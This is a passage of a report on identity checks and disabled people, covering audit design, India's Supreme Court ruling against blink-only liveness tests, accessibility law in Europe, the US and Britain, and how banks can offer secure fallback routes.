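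Grouping people by what they can do usually works better than grouping them by diagnosis. A stroke may affect someone's speech, one hand, one eyelid or none of these. People who cannot close their eyes, whether from paralysis or a burn, face the same barrier in a blink test. For a camera-based identity check, five groups would cover the most likely problems.

| Group | Steps most likely to fail |
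|---|---|
| Cannot blink, smile or turn the head on request | Active liveness test |
| Cannot see the screen well enough to aim a camera | Document picture and selfie |
| Cannot hold a phone or card steady | Document picture and selfie |
| Has difficulty following several instructions in order | Any step with a time limit |
| Has a face with unusual skin, shape or symmetry | Passive liveness test and face matching |

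A diagnosis can be useful for the last group, which is about appearance. Software that underestimates the age of adults with Down syndrome responds to how they look, not what they can do. A diagnosis also helps with recruitment, since many charities serve people with a particular condition.

Grouping people by function rather than diagnosis has a legal advantage in the United States. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that people can qualify as disabled under the Americans with Disabilities Act without a diagnosis. A test limited to people with medical proof would therefore leave out some people the law protects.

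Neither kind of grouping will be perfect. Blanco-Gonzalo and colleagues found large differences within their groups, and some participants belonged to several. Testers should let people join every group that applies, and record the equipment each person uses and any step where they fail.

### Recording disability without exposing people

Few large audits record disability. GSA, the US government agency that ran the study by Fatima and colleagues, asked participants about race, ethnicity, gender, age, income and education. If 1% of the 3,991 participants had a facial difference, the study included about 40 such people, but their results could not be identified. *DeepFense* (El Kheir, Das and colleagues, 2026) evaluated more than 400 synthetic-speech detectors and reported biases related to audio quality, the speaker's gender and language, but not disability.

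The audits that include disability are narrower. FairSSD covers stuttering, and Rondina and colleagues studied Down syndrome. The Face Equality International survey covers many conditions but records users' experiences rather than error rates.

Privacy is one good reason for caution. An employer or insurer could misuse a record of someone's disability, and people in a small group are easy to identify. If a study publishes a result for its two blind participants, anyone who knows that a friend was one of them can learn a lot about that friend. Removing names does not fully solve the problem, because a picture of a face may reveal a condition.

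A service can test its checks on a separate panel of volunteers instead of adding a disability field to every customer's account. The panel's organisers can ask only about abilities that matter to the check, store the answers apart from names and pictures, and let people skip questions. Fatima and colleagues describe similar precautions in their study, where the companies being tested had to delete all data within 24 hours of each transaction and the university researchers received only de-identified data.

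Ordinary customer records can also help, even if they contain no information about disability. A log might show that 3% of users never get past the "open your eyes" step. The log can't show who these users are, but the company can use it to choose which step to test with the panel.

### A feasible audit

A useful audit of an identity check could recruit 60 people for each of the five groups and 300 people without a relevant disability, for a total of 600, or fewer if some people belong to several groups. GSA recruited more than six times as many people between August 2023 and April 2024.

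1. **Fix the rules in advance.** Define the groups, the product version, the threshold and the highest acceptable failure rate before testing begins. Success means completing the whole check without help.
2. **Start small.** Watch about ten people from each group use the check. If several fail for the same reason, the company should fix the problem before the auditor recruits the rest.
3. **Test in realistic conditions.** Participants use their own phones and assistive technology at home. GSA also had volunteers complete its tests on their own, outside a laboratory.
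4. **Count everyone who starts.** Record capture failures, time-outs, people who give up and people who need help, along with the step where each problem occurred. Ask those who decline to take part why.
5. **Count people, not attempts.** Report how many pass the first time and how many pass after the permitted retries. Invite some participants back after a few months, since faces and abilities change.
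6. **Test attacks on the same version.** Use the same threshold, so that a company cannot improve one result by making the other worse.
7. **Publish numbers with their limits.** Give the number of people and a 95% confidence interval for each group, and combine groups that are small enough to identify someone.

If an audit tests 60 people in a group and none of them fail, it rules out a failure rate above 5% for that group. An audit of this size would also usually detect a failure rate of 10% or more if the comparison group's rate is 1%. It would find most of the barriers that shut out a large share of a group, but it could not confirm that a product treats every group equally.

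Several companies can test their products with the same panel, which spreads the cost of recruitment and removes differences between panels. Each of GSA's participants tried five products in random order.

For some rare conditions, testers may be unable to recruit even 60 people. They can still find out whether a particular person can complete the check. One person who cannot close either eye is enough to show that a blink test needs an alternative.

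## Law and technical standards

Pragya Prasun, who survived an acid attack in India, cannot blink. NDTV reports that when she tried to open an account at an ICICI Bank branch in July 2023, staff insisted that she blink for a "live photograph". She said in her petition that the bank made an exception only after an uproar on social media, according to Moneylife's *Supreme Court Issues 20 Directions to Ease KYC for Visually Impaired*. She and other survivors asked the Supreme Court of India to order alternatives for everyone in their position. Amar Jain, a blind lawyer, brought a second petition. The court decided both on 30 April 2025 in *Pragya Prasun and Others v. Union of India and Others*.

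The petitions concern "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which Indian law requires banks to run to prevent money laundering. Phone companies, insurers and pension funds run them too, and the survivors had also been unable to buy SIM cards.

Jain's petition also stated that face checks gave too little guidance on lining up with the camera, that some checks required customers to read text from the screen, and that codes expired after 30 seconds. Banks could reject an application if they noticed somebody prompting the customer, so a blind person could fail for accepting help. The government's rules also bar anyone else from appearing in the live photograph.

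### A blink that no rule required

The Reserve Bank of India, which regulates the country's banks, told the court that its rules had never required customers to blink, and that staff could vary their questions in a video interview to confirm that the customer was live. It also said it could not add the petitioners' suggestions to the digital KYC process because the government had set that process in its money-laundering rules.

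Other regulators gave similar answers. The securities regulator said firms could also look for a nod or a change of expression, or ask the customer to hold up a one-time code. The telecommunications department said it had not made blinking the only test. The department had abolished paper checks for new mobile connections from January 2024, then restored them for disabled customers in March, after Prasun complained.

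If these accounts are right, companies chose to require the blink. That is a fair defence of the wording of the rules, but it does little to excuse the regulators, because a rule that requires proof of life without specifying a method lets a bank pick one that some customers cannot use. Branch staff may then present that method as the law. In Prasun's case the blink also proved very little. Under the government's procedure for digital KYC, an authorised officer meets the customer and takes the photograph, so the bank already had a witness that she was there.

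### What the court ordered

The Supreme Court of India relied first on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act 2016, which gave the petitioners a right to accessibility and reasonable accommodation in digital KYC. It also held that the constitutional right to life includes a "right to digital access", because people increasingly need digital platforms to reach health care, education and public services. The judges mentioned rural residents, older people and linguistic minorities as well as disabled people.

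In *Access Denied*, Simte (2025) notes that the judgment does not directly address manual labourers whose fingerprints have worn away or older people whose irises no longer scan, but argues that its reasoning could support their claims later.

The court issued 20 directions. Four matter most here:

- **Liveness.** The Reserve Bank must issue guidelines telling companies to adopt ways of testing liveness other than blinking.
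- **Audits.** Companies must have certified professionals audit their accessibility periodically, and must include blind people when testing a new app, website or feature.
- **Paper.** The paper-based process must continue. This direction amends the telecommunications notice that had abolished it, so it protects people buying a SIM card more clearly than people opening a bank account.
- **Human review.** A designated officer must have the power to "override automated rejections" when an accessibility problem prevented verification.

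The directions set no deadlines. The testing requirement names blind people but not people with facial differences, so a company could comply without anyone like Prasun trying its app. Human review depends on somebody recognising that an accessibility problem caused the rejection, which is difficult when the software shows only that the check failed.

Another direction requires the authorities to design forms that record the type and percentage of a customer's disability, so that companies can offer suitable help. This could create a new problem for people with scarred faces who don't want a bank to keep that record, and for people without a formal assessment, who have no percentage to enter.

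### What has happened since

Within two weeks of the judgment, the Department of Telecommunications told mobile operators to follow the court's directions (*Implementation of Hon'ble Supreme Court Judgment dated 30.04.2025*, 2025).

On 14 August 2025, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) added the sentence "The liveness check shall not result in exclusion of person with special needs" to the banking rules. It also barred companies from rejecting an application "without application of mind" and required the officer concerned to record the reasons for any rejection.

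This is a clear improvement for a customer who wants to complain, but it is less than the court asked for. The amendment names no alternative to blinking. It adds the new sentence to the paragraph on video interviews but does not change the annex on live photographs, which the court had specifically mentioned. A companion circular, the Reserve Bank of India's *Compliance with Hon’ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (2025), tells companies to comply with the judgment "as applicable", so each company has to work out which directions apply to it.

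Housing finance companies, which lend to home buyers, got separate instructions from their supervisor, the National Housing Bank. Its *Compliance with IS 17802 (Part I & Part II) standards* (2025) urged them to meet India's accessibility standard for technology before it became compulsory. Its *Implementation of Accessibility related instructions* (2026), a letter issued on 30 January, summarises the judgment, cites the Reserve Bank's rules, which had moved into a new set of directions in November 2025, and advises companies to comply. The bank set no date in the letter and did not ask companies to report what they had done.

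On 8 November 2024, the Supreme Court ordered the government to write the compulsory accessibility rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Tells Centre to Plug Gaps in Disability Accessibility Rules* (2026). The rules were still not final in late July 2026, when the court told the government to consider experts' suggestions thoroughly (Mohanty, *SC tells Centre to discuss disability act with experts*, 2026).

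The best evidence on compliance comes from Jain's return to court over Aadhaar, India's national identity system. Many blind people still cannot complete its face authentication without help, although they need Aadhaar for pensions, food rations and banking. The Reserve Bank added Aadhaar face authentication to the know-your-customer (KYC) rules in an August 2025 amendment. Jain told the judges that no workable solution existed despite their earlier directions. On 16 November 2026 the court warned the government and the Aadhaar authority that they would face contempt proceedings unless they produced a detailed response and a fixed timeline (Mohanty, 2026, *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication*).

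The judgment has not settled the matter for other identity checks either. Bakshi (2026) reports in *NEET-UG : Supreme Court To Hear Plea Seeking Alternative Verification Methods* that the court scheduled a hearing for 21 September on whether a disabled candidate for India's medical entrance exam could prove their identity another way.

These documents show that regulators passed on the court's orders, but not what happened at bank counters. There appears to be no published data on how many banks offer an alternative liveness test, what the audits found, or how often an officer has overridden a rejection.

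### Europe's rule against relying on one characteristic

The European standard EN 301 549 sets accessibility requirements for technology, and India's standard draws heavily on it. Under the 2021 version of EN 301 549, technology must not rely on one particular biological characteristic as the only means of identifying a user. The alternative may be another biometric or a non-biometric method such as a PIN. A note recommends using dissimilar characteristics, such as a face and a fingerprint, because a disabled person is then more likely to have at least one of them.

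Under this rule, a bank that replaced the blink with a head turn would still not comply, because both tests rely on the face. Adding a fingerprint check would satisfy the wording, but a bank usually has no fingerprint on file for a new customer. In practice, the alternative has to be a check by a member of staff or a different kind of evidence.

The standard does not specify how quick the alternative must be, or whether a trip to a branch counts as one. It also does not help someone who can use neither of the two biometrics offered. It is not itself a law, so it binds a company only through legislation or a contract.

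National laws based on the European Accessibility Act have applied since 28 June 2025. The Act covers consumer banking, online shopping, and products such as phones and cash machines. Covered products must offer "an alternative to biometrics identification and control" and protect users' privacy when they use accessibility features. Banks' identification methods must be "perceivable, operable, understandable and robust".

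A person who cannot blink cannot operate a blink test, so a bank would struggle to defend offering no other check. The Act is less helpful to someone who follows every instruction but is rejected by the software because of facial scars. That person has operated the check successfully, and the Act sets no limit on false rejections.

The Act exempts service companies with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets. Larger companies can argue that a required change would impose a disproportionate burden or fundamentally alter the service. Service providers can also keep using some older equipment until June 2030. In 2022 the European Commission asked the standards bodies to revise EN 301 549 to support the Act, which should eventually give companies more precise requirements to test against.

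The EU's AI Act adds little protection for disabled people in identity checks. Companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems must meet the EU's accessibility laws and examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. But the high-risk list excludes biometric systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as the face match in a banking app. The list does include software that monitors students for cheating. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2027.

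### The web guidelines on logging in

W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines grade their requirements from A to AAA, and laws usually demand the middle level, AA. Version 2.2, from October 2023, added an AA requirement on logging in. A site may not make people pass a "cognitive function test", such as remembering a password or solving a puzzle, unless one of four conditions applies:

1. The site offers another way to log in that involves no such test.
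2. Something helps the user complete it, such as a password manager that fills in the field.
3. The test is to recognise objects.
4. The test is to identify a picture or other non-text content that the user gave the site earlier.

Under the second condition, a bank that blocks pasting into login fields, and so blocks password managers, fails the requirement unless it offers another method.

The third condition lets a site keep asking people to pick out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs. Blind people then depend on the older requirement to offer a version that uses another sense. The strictest level, AAA, removes the exceptions for recognizing objects and users' own pictures, but few laws require that level.

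The login requirement probably does not reach the CAPTCHAs on sign-up forms, since authentication ordinarily means confirming an existing user.

A site can meet both the web guidelines and the European rule on biometrics in EN 301 549, yet still leave some disabled people unable to log in. Suppose it offers a choice between a memory puzzle and a face scan. This satisfies the web guidelines because the face scan is an alternative to the puzzle, and it satisfies EN 301 549 because the puzzle is an alternative to the face scan. Someone whose stroke has affected both their memory and their face may be unable to use either.

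A different requirement, added in version 2.1 of the guidelines, comes closest to covering blink tests. Any function that people operate by moving their body must also work with ordinary on-screen controls, unless the movement is essential. A company would probably argue that movement is essential to a liveness test, and the guidelines do not settle whether it is when other evidence shows that the person is present.

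### US guidelines and disability law

NIST's 2025 digital identity guidelines apply to federal agencies and influence many private services. They set accuracy limits but allow some choice of method. A service can reach the middle of three assurance levels without automated face matching, for example by having a trained employee compare the applicant with their identity document. The guidelines also recognise "process assistants", who may help with translation or accessibility but take no part in the decision.

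The guidelines do not require a service to offer all of these options, and a service may leave out trusted referees. An applicant who fails the camera check therefore has no general right under the guidelines to a decision by a person.

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to give disabled people access to information that is "comparable" to other people's, unless this would be an undue burden. Its technical standards also prohibit biometrics as the only means of identification, unless the device offers at least two biometric options that use different biological characteristics. That rule is in the chapter on hardware, so it covers a fingerprint reader on a government kiosk more clearly than a selfie check on a government website.

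The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers state and local governments and businesses open to the public. A business may not impose conditions that tend to screen out disabled people unless it can show that the conditions are necessary. In a dispute over a blink test, the main question would be whether the bank could confirm in some other way that the customer was present. Courts disagree about how far the Act covers businesses that exist only online, so a customer of a bank without branches may first have to argue that the law applies.

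State and local governments have more specific duties under a 2024 rule, which requires their websites and apps, including those run by contractors, to meet version 2.1 of the web guidelines at level AA. In April 2026 the Department of Justice postponed the deadline from 24 April 2026 to 26 April 2027 for governments serving 50,000 or more people, and from 26 April 2027 to 26 April 2028 for smaller ones. The general ban on discrimination applies in the meantime. Version 2.1 predates the login requirement, so a state benefits site could meet the rule with a memory puzzle on its login page.

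### Whether the alternative has to be as good

A bank can usually point to an alternative to an automated check, such as a branch, a phone line or a relative who can help. But using one may mean that a disabled customer has to wait a week for an appointment or read a password aloud to a stranger. The rules differ on whether such alternatives are adequate.

| Rule | Must there be an alternative? | Must it be as fast? | Must it be private and independent? |
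|---|---|---|---|
| Indian judgment and banking rules | Yes | No time limit | The court stresses both, but the banking rules guarantee neither |
| EN 301 549 | Yes, to any single biometric | Not stated | It lists privacy as a user need |
| European Accessibility Act | Yes, for products; banks' methods must be operable | Products must allow enough time | Privacy, for accessibility features |
| Web guidelines 2.2, login | Yes, with exceptions | Not stated | Not stated |
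| US identity guidelines | Recommended | Not stated | They allow helpers |
| ADA rules on communication | Yes, within limits | It must be "timely" | Yes, both |

The clearest legal standard is in the ADA's communication rules, which require aids and services for disabled people to be provided in good time and "in such a way as to protect the privacy and independence" of the person. A blind customer could use this rule against a bank whose only alternative to an automated check is to bring a sighted friend, although the bank can still plead undue burden. The rule fits less well when a customer can communicate with the software without difficulty but it rejects their face, because that is not obviously a failure of communication.

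In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. The Court of Appeal applied a similar duty under an earlier law in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Allen* (2009). A customer who used a wheelchair could not get into his branch in Sheffield, and the bank offered him internet and telephone banking instead. The court upheld an order to install a lift, because the purpose of the duty was to bring disabled customers as close as reasonably possible to the service everybody else received.

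Under that reasoning, a bank could not always answer a complaint about its app's blink test by telling the customer to visit a branch. If other customers can open an account at home in five minutes, the bank would need to explain why it could not reasonably offer a video interview or a different liveness test. No British court appears to have decided such a case, and what counts as reasonable would depend on cost and the risk of fraud.

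The Indian Supreme Court's 2025 directions mostly require that alternatives exist. Mohanty reports that by November 2026 the judges were treating blind people as excluded if they could not complete face authentication independently, even if a helper could get them through it.

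## Designing checks that admit disabled people and still stop attackers

Security teams have good reason to be wary of fallback routes, because attackers can use them too and will choose whichever route is weakest. Suppose a bank's selfie check lets through 0.1% of attacks and its fallback lets through 2%. A gang that makes 10,000 attempts would open 10 accounts through the selfie check or 200 through the fallback. Spending more on the selfie check would not help, because the gang would use the fallback. Thomson Reuters similarly warns that banks that advertise how easy their identity checks are attract criminals, who quickly exploit the checks.

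The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the gang can make as many attempts on one route as on the other and the accounts opened through each are worth the same. A bank can change both conditions, and it can also strengthen the fallback itself.

### Making the fallback less attractive to attackers

NIST requires an identity service to design its routes so that they "provide comparable assurance in aggregate", which means the evidence can differ as long as the overall strength is similar. If the bank adds a second check that stops 95% of the attackers who get past the fallback's first one, 0.1% of attackers get through both (0.02 × 0.05), the same as with the selfie. For the second check, the bank could post a code to an address in official records, or make a tiny deposit into the applicant's existing account and ask the applicant to report the amount. It cannot use questions about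 a person's history, because NIST does not accept them as proof of identity.

A second check works this well only if it fails for different reasons from the first. A stranger with a stolen passport is unlikely to receive the victim's post, but a relative in the same house might get both, a risk NIST acknowledges. More checks also turn away more genuine people.

Human review reduces the number of attempts attackers can make. A program might try the selfie check 10,000 times in a day and open 10 accounts. If the fallback is a video call and attackers book 50 of the day's 100 appointments, they open one account at the 2% rate. They also take half the appointments from people who need them, so the bank has to screen bookings. Delay has a similar effect. NIST considers a code sent by post a reasonable deterrent to high-volume fraud, partly because criminals have to wait for their reward, but the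 wait also delays genuine customers who need the account to receive their wages.

The bank can also limit what a new account can do. If a thief can take £10,000 through an account opened with a selfie but only £500 through one opened with the fallback, the expected loss per attempt is £10 in both cases. FATF, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, describes limited accounts in Singapore that cover basic banking needs under closer monitoring. But those accounts are for people who pose a higher risk, such as those who have committed serious financial crimes. Being unable to take a selfie doesn't suggest that someone is a criminal, so the bank should lift any limit once the customer provides further evidence.

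An in-person fallback is sometimes more secure than an online check. FedPayments Improvement, a US Federal Reserve website, notes that online account opening lacks the safeguards of a meeting where staff can examine documents and question the customer. caalley's *Banks bring back in-person verification as digital fraud risks escalate* (2025) reports that large Indian banks brought back branch visits after a rise in fraud through mule accounts, which criminals use to move stolen money. Sending a disabled customer to a branch may therefore be secure, but it doesn't help someone who cannot get there.

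The US Social Security Administration's checks on phone claims were an informal, large-scale test of the weakest-route argument. In April 2025, after senior politicians made false claims about how common Social Security fraud was, the agency began running anti-fraud software on benefit claims made by phone and holding them for three days. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reports that the software flagged fewer than 1% of over 110,000 claims, and that only two had a high probability of being fraudulent. The processing of retirement claims slowed by 25%. The agency dropped the hold in May.

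The software may have missed some fraud, but it found no sign that criminals were using the phone line in large numbers. But in about four weeks, phone requests to change bank details involving over 20,000 Social Security numbers failed a security measure. The agency said that up to 72% of those people did not resubmit, and called this a strong indication that many of the attempts were not legitimate. Nextgov/FCW points out that some of them may have been real people who gave up. Changes to bank details still plausibly attract more fraud than new claims, because a successful change redirects the next payment, while a new claim has to get through staff checks before any money is paid.

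### Removing a check or reusing an earlier one

Before building a fallback, a service should find out whether it needs the check. O'Connor worked with a team that spent a lot of time trying to make a pattern-drawing login accessible, then found that no users, disabled or not, liked or understood it. Sajka and colleagues advise website owners to consider the purpose and effectiveness of a CAPTCHA before adopting it and to monitor it closely afterwards. If a check stops almost no attacks, removing it barely reduces security and helps everyone it was turning away. A site could test this by switching off its CAPTCHA for a random tenth of visitors and comparing the rate of spam from them with the rate from everyone else.

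Services could also drop repeated checks. One person Oommen and Sharma interviewed had to present documents and answer questions on every call and visit to Social Security, even after the agency had approved the claim. Another had to upload identity documents for each medical appointment. Some participants wanted a digital credential they could obtain once and reuse. One suggested keeping it on the user's device, which would send only a confirmation to each service.

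NIST already lets people prove their identity partly by signing in to an existing account, such as one at a bank. This spares them another photograph, but it does not help someone who could never open the first account. It also means that a thief who takes over one account can use it to open others. Services that accept an earlier verification therefore need to know how strict it was and how well the account's sign-in protects against takeover.

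Passkeys can protect that sign-in without a password or a texted code. The customer unlocks their device with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN, and the device uses a stored secret key to answer the website's request. The customer has nothing to copy, which helps people with dyslexia or limited hand use, and a fake website cannot collect the key. O'Connor considers passkeys safer and more accessible than codes but gives no measurements, and warns that some customers lack the hardware or the confidence to rely on them alone.

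A passkey shows that the same customer has come back, so it can make repeat identity checks rarer but cannot replace the one done when an account opens. NIST's 2025 guidelines allow synced passkeys, which work on several of the customer's devices, so a customer who loses a phone may not have to prove their identity again from the beginning.

### Choice, guidance and better software

Oommen and Sharma's participants most consistently asked for several equivalent ways to prove their identity. One pointed out that every method excludes somebody, so none should be compulsory. Services often reveal the alternatives only after a failure, and by then some people have given up. FICO's *Do Identity Checks Stop People from Opening Bank Accounts?* describes a survey in which 10% of respondents said they would abandon an application if they had to finish it by phone, by post or at a branch. FICO sells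 fraud-prevention software, and people don't predict their own behaviour very reliably, but the number is large enough to justify showing the options at the start. The service then has to maintain every route and test each one against attacks.

Spoken or vibrating guidance is probably the most useful improvement to a camera check for the risk it adds. It helps blind people aim the camera and gives attackers nothing new, because they can already see the instructions on the screen. The direct evidence is thin and comes mainly from one participant who could use Face ID without help but needed help with ID.me. Participants also wanted confirmation after every step. Explaining a failed liveness test takes more care. Telling the user "move the phone left" is harmless, but a fraudster who is told "your skin looks artificial" would know which part of the mask to improve.

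When software rejects people because it was trained on few faces or voices like theirs, it needs more varied training data, and guidance won't help. The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, collects recordings from people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome and cerebral palsy so that developers can improve speech recognition. Such recordings could help software recognize a spoken passphrase. A synthetic-speech detector would also need to be trained on fakes of the same voices, or it might learn to treat all unusual speech as genuine.

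Training on more varied data has had encouraging but mixed results. It greatly improved a fake-voice detector and expression-recognition software, but reportedly made a self-driving model more confident in overlooking a wheelchair user. Collecting recordings or photographs also takes time and requires the consent of people who may not want a company to keep their voice or image.

Personal calibration adjusts a check to one person. A bank could measure how far a customer's eyelid normally closes and set its blink test to look for that movement instead of a full blink. This is safest for returning customers, because the bank has no trusted record to calibrate against when an account opens. A thief opening an account could hold up a mask and have the software record its movements as normal. The bank should therefore record a customer's normal movement only after they have proved their identity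 in another way. It would also need to test whether accepting a smaller movement lets through more replayed videos.

### Video calls, branches and people who can vouch

ID.me, which sells selfie checks and so has an interest in defending them, has argued to NIST that the selfie check is critical for stopping mass fraud, and that the savings could pay for better help for people who cannot get through. Even so, it makes sense for software to handle most cases so that staff have time for the exceptions.

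Staff who check identity by video can reintroduce the barrier the customer came to them to avoid. NIST requires these checks to include unpredictable requests, such as to move or to pass an object between the face and the camera, because they may expose a deepfake. Staff need a range of requests so that a person who cannot turn their head can tilt the camera or hold up an object instead.

Staff also have to distinguish help from coaching. The Reserve Bank of India's 2021 ban on prompting customers during video identification could apply to a criminal telling a victim what to say, but also to a sister telling a blind customer to hold the card higher. NIST requires trusted referees to learn that distress and confusion can be signs of manipulation. Their training should also explain that anxious people and people with intellectual disabilities may show both without being manipulated.

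A referee can do little without the power to overrule the software, which is why India's Supreme Court ordered banks to give an officer that power. It also gives criminals a reason to bribe or deceive the officer. NIST requires controls against collusion and a record of each referee's decision, including why the case needed a referee. Having a second employee check a random sample of approvals would add some protection at modest cost.

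Vouching helps people who lack documents or cannot present them. Under NIST's rules, the person who vouches must pass an identity check at least as strict as the applicant's, and the service may ask for proof of their relationship. A relative who controls a disabled person's money could abuse that role, and some people have nobody to ask, so an institution may be a better choice. FATF describes a Swedish scheme in which the migration agency confirms asylum seekers' identities to banks online, and a hospital or disability service could perhaps do the same for its clients. The Swedish scheme shows that this can work, but not how often fraudsters would exploit it.

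### When software refers uncertain cases to a person

When a model's score doesn't clearly show whether a face is real, the software can leave the decision to a member of staff, which researchers call abstention. In the earlier invented liveness test, with ten attacks and ten genuine people, two of whom had facial paralysis, the software could accept scores above 72, reject scores below 40 and refer the rest. It would then make no mistakes in the cases it decided, and staff would review seven cases, three of them genuine people. Those three would include both people with facial paralysis and one of the other eight.

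These two people avoid a wrongful rejection, but they have to wait while most other applicants go straight through. A third person with paralysis, whose face scored 30, would not get a referral, because the software would give a wrong result with high confidence.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports both problems in real data. Letting models abstain raised average accuracy on all five collections of images and text studied, but the benefits were uneven. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, leaving half the cases undecided raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group with the worst results and from 77% to 95% for the group with the next-worst, so the gap grew from 12 percentage points to 20. In a test of recognising hair colour in photographs, accuracy fell for the group with the worst results, because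 the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was confident.

None of the five collections concerned disability or identity checks. Jones and colleagues also measured accuracy only on the cases the model decided, so good human decisions on the rest could still leave everyone better off. As a partial remedy, they trained the model to be about equally accurate for every group before letting it abstain, and abstention then helped all the groups. But this training requires group labels, which developers rarely have for disability.

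Referral also raises a legal question. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines lenders and criminal justice agencies whose staff make decisions with the help of a model. If the software withholds uncertain predictions, applicants from groups with little training data are more likely to wait longer and to depend on an individual loan officer's judgment. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act. They think it is legally safer to show staff every prediction and attach a warning to the uncertain ones, but they are unsure whether this leads to better decisions.

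Their argument does not transfer neatly to a bank's app, which approves most applicants without any human involvement, but the concern about delay still applies. A bank can reduce delay by reviewing referred cases within minutes. It should also have staff review confident rejections, such as that of the person who scored 30. Sargeant and colleagues cite research showing that people often follow a model's recommendation even when it is wrong, so an employee who sees the warning "probably fake" next to a scarred face may just agree. It would be better for the employee to compare the face with the document before seeing the score.

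### Whether anyone should have to declare a disability

If a bank reserved its alternative routes for customers who declare a disability, fewer people would use them, but attackers could still get in by making a false declaration. Requiring a doctor's letter would stop some thieves, but it would also exclude people without a diagnosis and require bank staff to authenticate letters, which have far fewer security features than passports.

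Opening the routes to everyone takes more staff time. Suppose 10,000 people apply each month and 3% of them cannot use the camera check. If only these 300 people book a 15-minute video call, staff spend 75 hours a month on calls. If another 7% of applicants choose a call because they prefer it, the total rises to 250 hours. But nobody has to explain their face or hands to a stranger before getting help, and the route also serves someone with a bandaged eye or a broken phone camera.

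Wide use of video calls also protects privacy. NIST requires services with several verification routes to record which one a customer took and to make this information available to the organisations that rely on the check. A record of a video call would reveal that a customer is disabled if only disabled people used that route, but it reveals very little if a tenth of all customers do.

Some customers will still want to tell their bank about a disability, for example so that it sends letters in braille or expects calls through a relay service. The bank may also have to ration an expensive service such as a home visit. In both cases it can ask what the person needs ("I can't travel to a branch") without asking for a diagnosis, and let them see and delete what it recorded. It is better to offer ordinary alternatives such as a video call to everyone than only to customers who declare a disability,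 and this seems worth the extra staff time.

### Redesigning a bank's account opening

A hypothetical bank receives 10,000 applications a month through its app. Applicants photograph an identity document, take a selfie, blink on request and enter a texted code within two minutes. After three failures, the app refers them to a branch.

The bank starts by paying a group of disabled people to try the app and help design its replacement. Some cannot blink, some are blind, and others have limited hand use, have an intellectual disability or use a speech-generating device. O'Connor recommends testing new methods with disabled users before building them, and cites ID.me's option of a landline call, which came from veterans who were getting stuck. The bank's security staff attend the same sessions so they can try to break any new route that somebody proposes. The group can also delay the launch,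 because a bank that has already bought its software may be tempted to ignore what the group says.

They agree on this process:

1. The first screen lists four routes, with what each requires and how long it takes. Applicants can use the camera check, sign in through an account at another bank, make a video call or visit a branch. They do not have to give a reason.
2. The camera check has a passive liveness test instead of a blink, and guides people with speech and vibration. After two failures at the same step, it offers the other routes and keeps everything the applicant has already entered.
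3. A trained employee reviews every automated rejection and can overrule it.
4. When an account opens, the bank writes to the customer's address in official records, so that a victim of identity theft can object.
5. Every new account can receive wages and pay bills at once, but for two weeks it cannot send large sums to new recipients. Because this applies to all routes, it does not single out disabled customers.
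6. Customers later sign in with a passkey, or with a code that they can receive by text, email or landline and have ten minutes to enter.

If the camera check rejects 900 people a month and staff spend ten minutes reviewing each case, the reviews take 150 hours a month, roughly the work of one full-time employee. Dropping the blink requirement may also weaken the liveness test, so the bank has to test the new version against masks, replays and deepfakes before launch, and choose another product if it does badly.

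After launch, the bank watches the results. GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats* reports that NIST wants organisations to track success, pass and fraud rates instead of setting up a system and forgetting about it. The bank's first month might look like this:

| Route | Started | Opened an account | Typical time | Confirmed frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
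| Camera check | 9,000 | 8,100 (90%) | 7 minutes | 8 |
| Account at another bank | 600 | 540 (90%) | 4 minutes | 0 |
| Video call | 300 | 210 (70%) | 2 days | 1 |
| Branch visit | 100 | 80 (80%) | 6 days | 0 |

Video calls have a fraud rate of 0.48%, nearly five times that of the camera check, but that figure is based on a single case, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.6%. The bank should investigate how that fraudster got through and wait for more data before deciding whether to close the video route.

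The 90 people who started the video route and never opened an account need attention sooner. Assuming that the check stopped 90 fraudsters would repeat Social Security's doubtful inference. The bank can ask a sample of them what happened. If most gave up during the two-day wait, the bank needs more appointments, and a stricter check would make matters worse.

Appeals are useful evidence too. If staff overturn 30 of 40 rejections on appeal, the software or its threshold is probably at fault. If there are few appeals or none, people may be unable to find or use the form. The bank can ask the design group to try the form, and to repeat the whole process after each software update, since a new version may reject someone the old one accepted.
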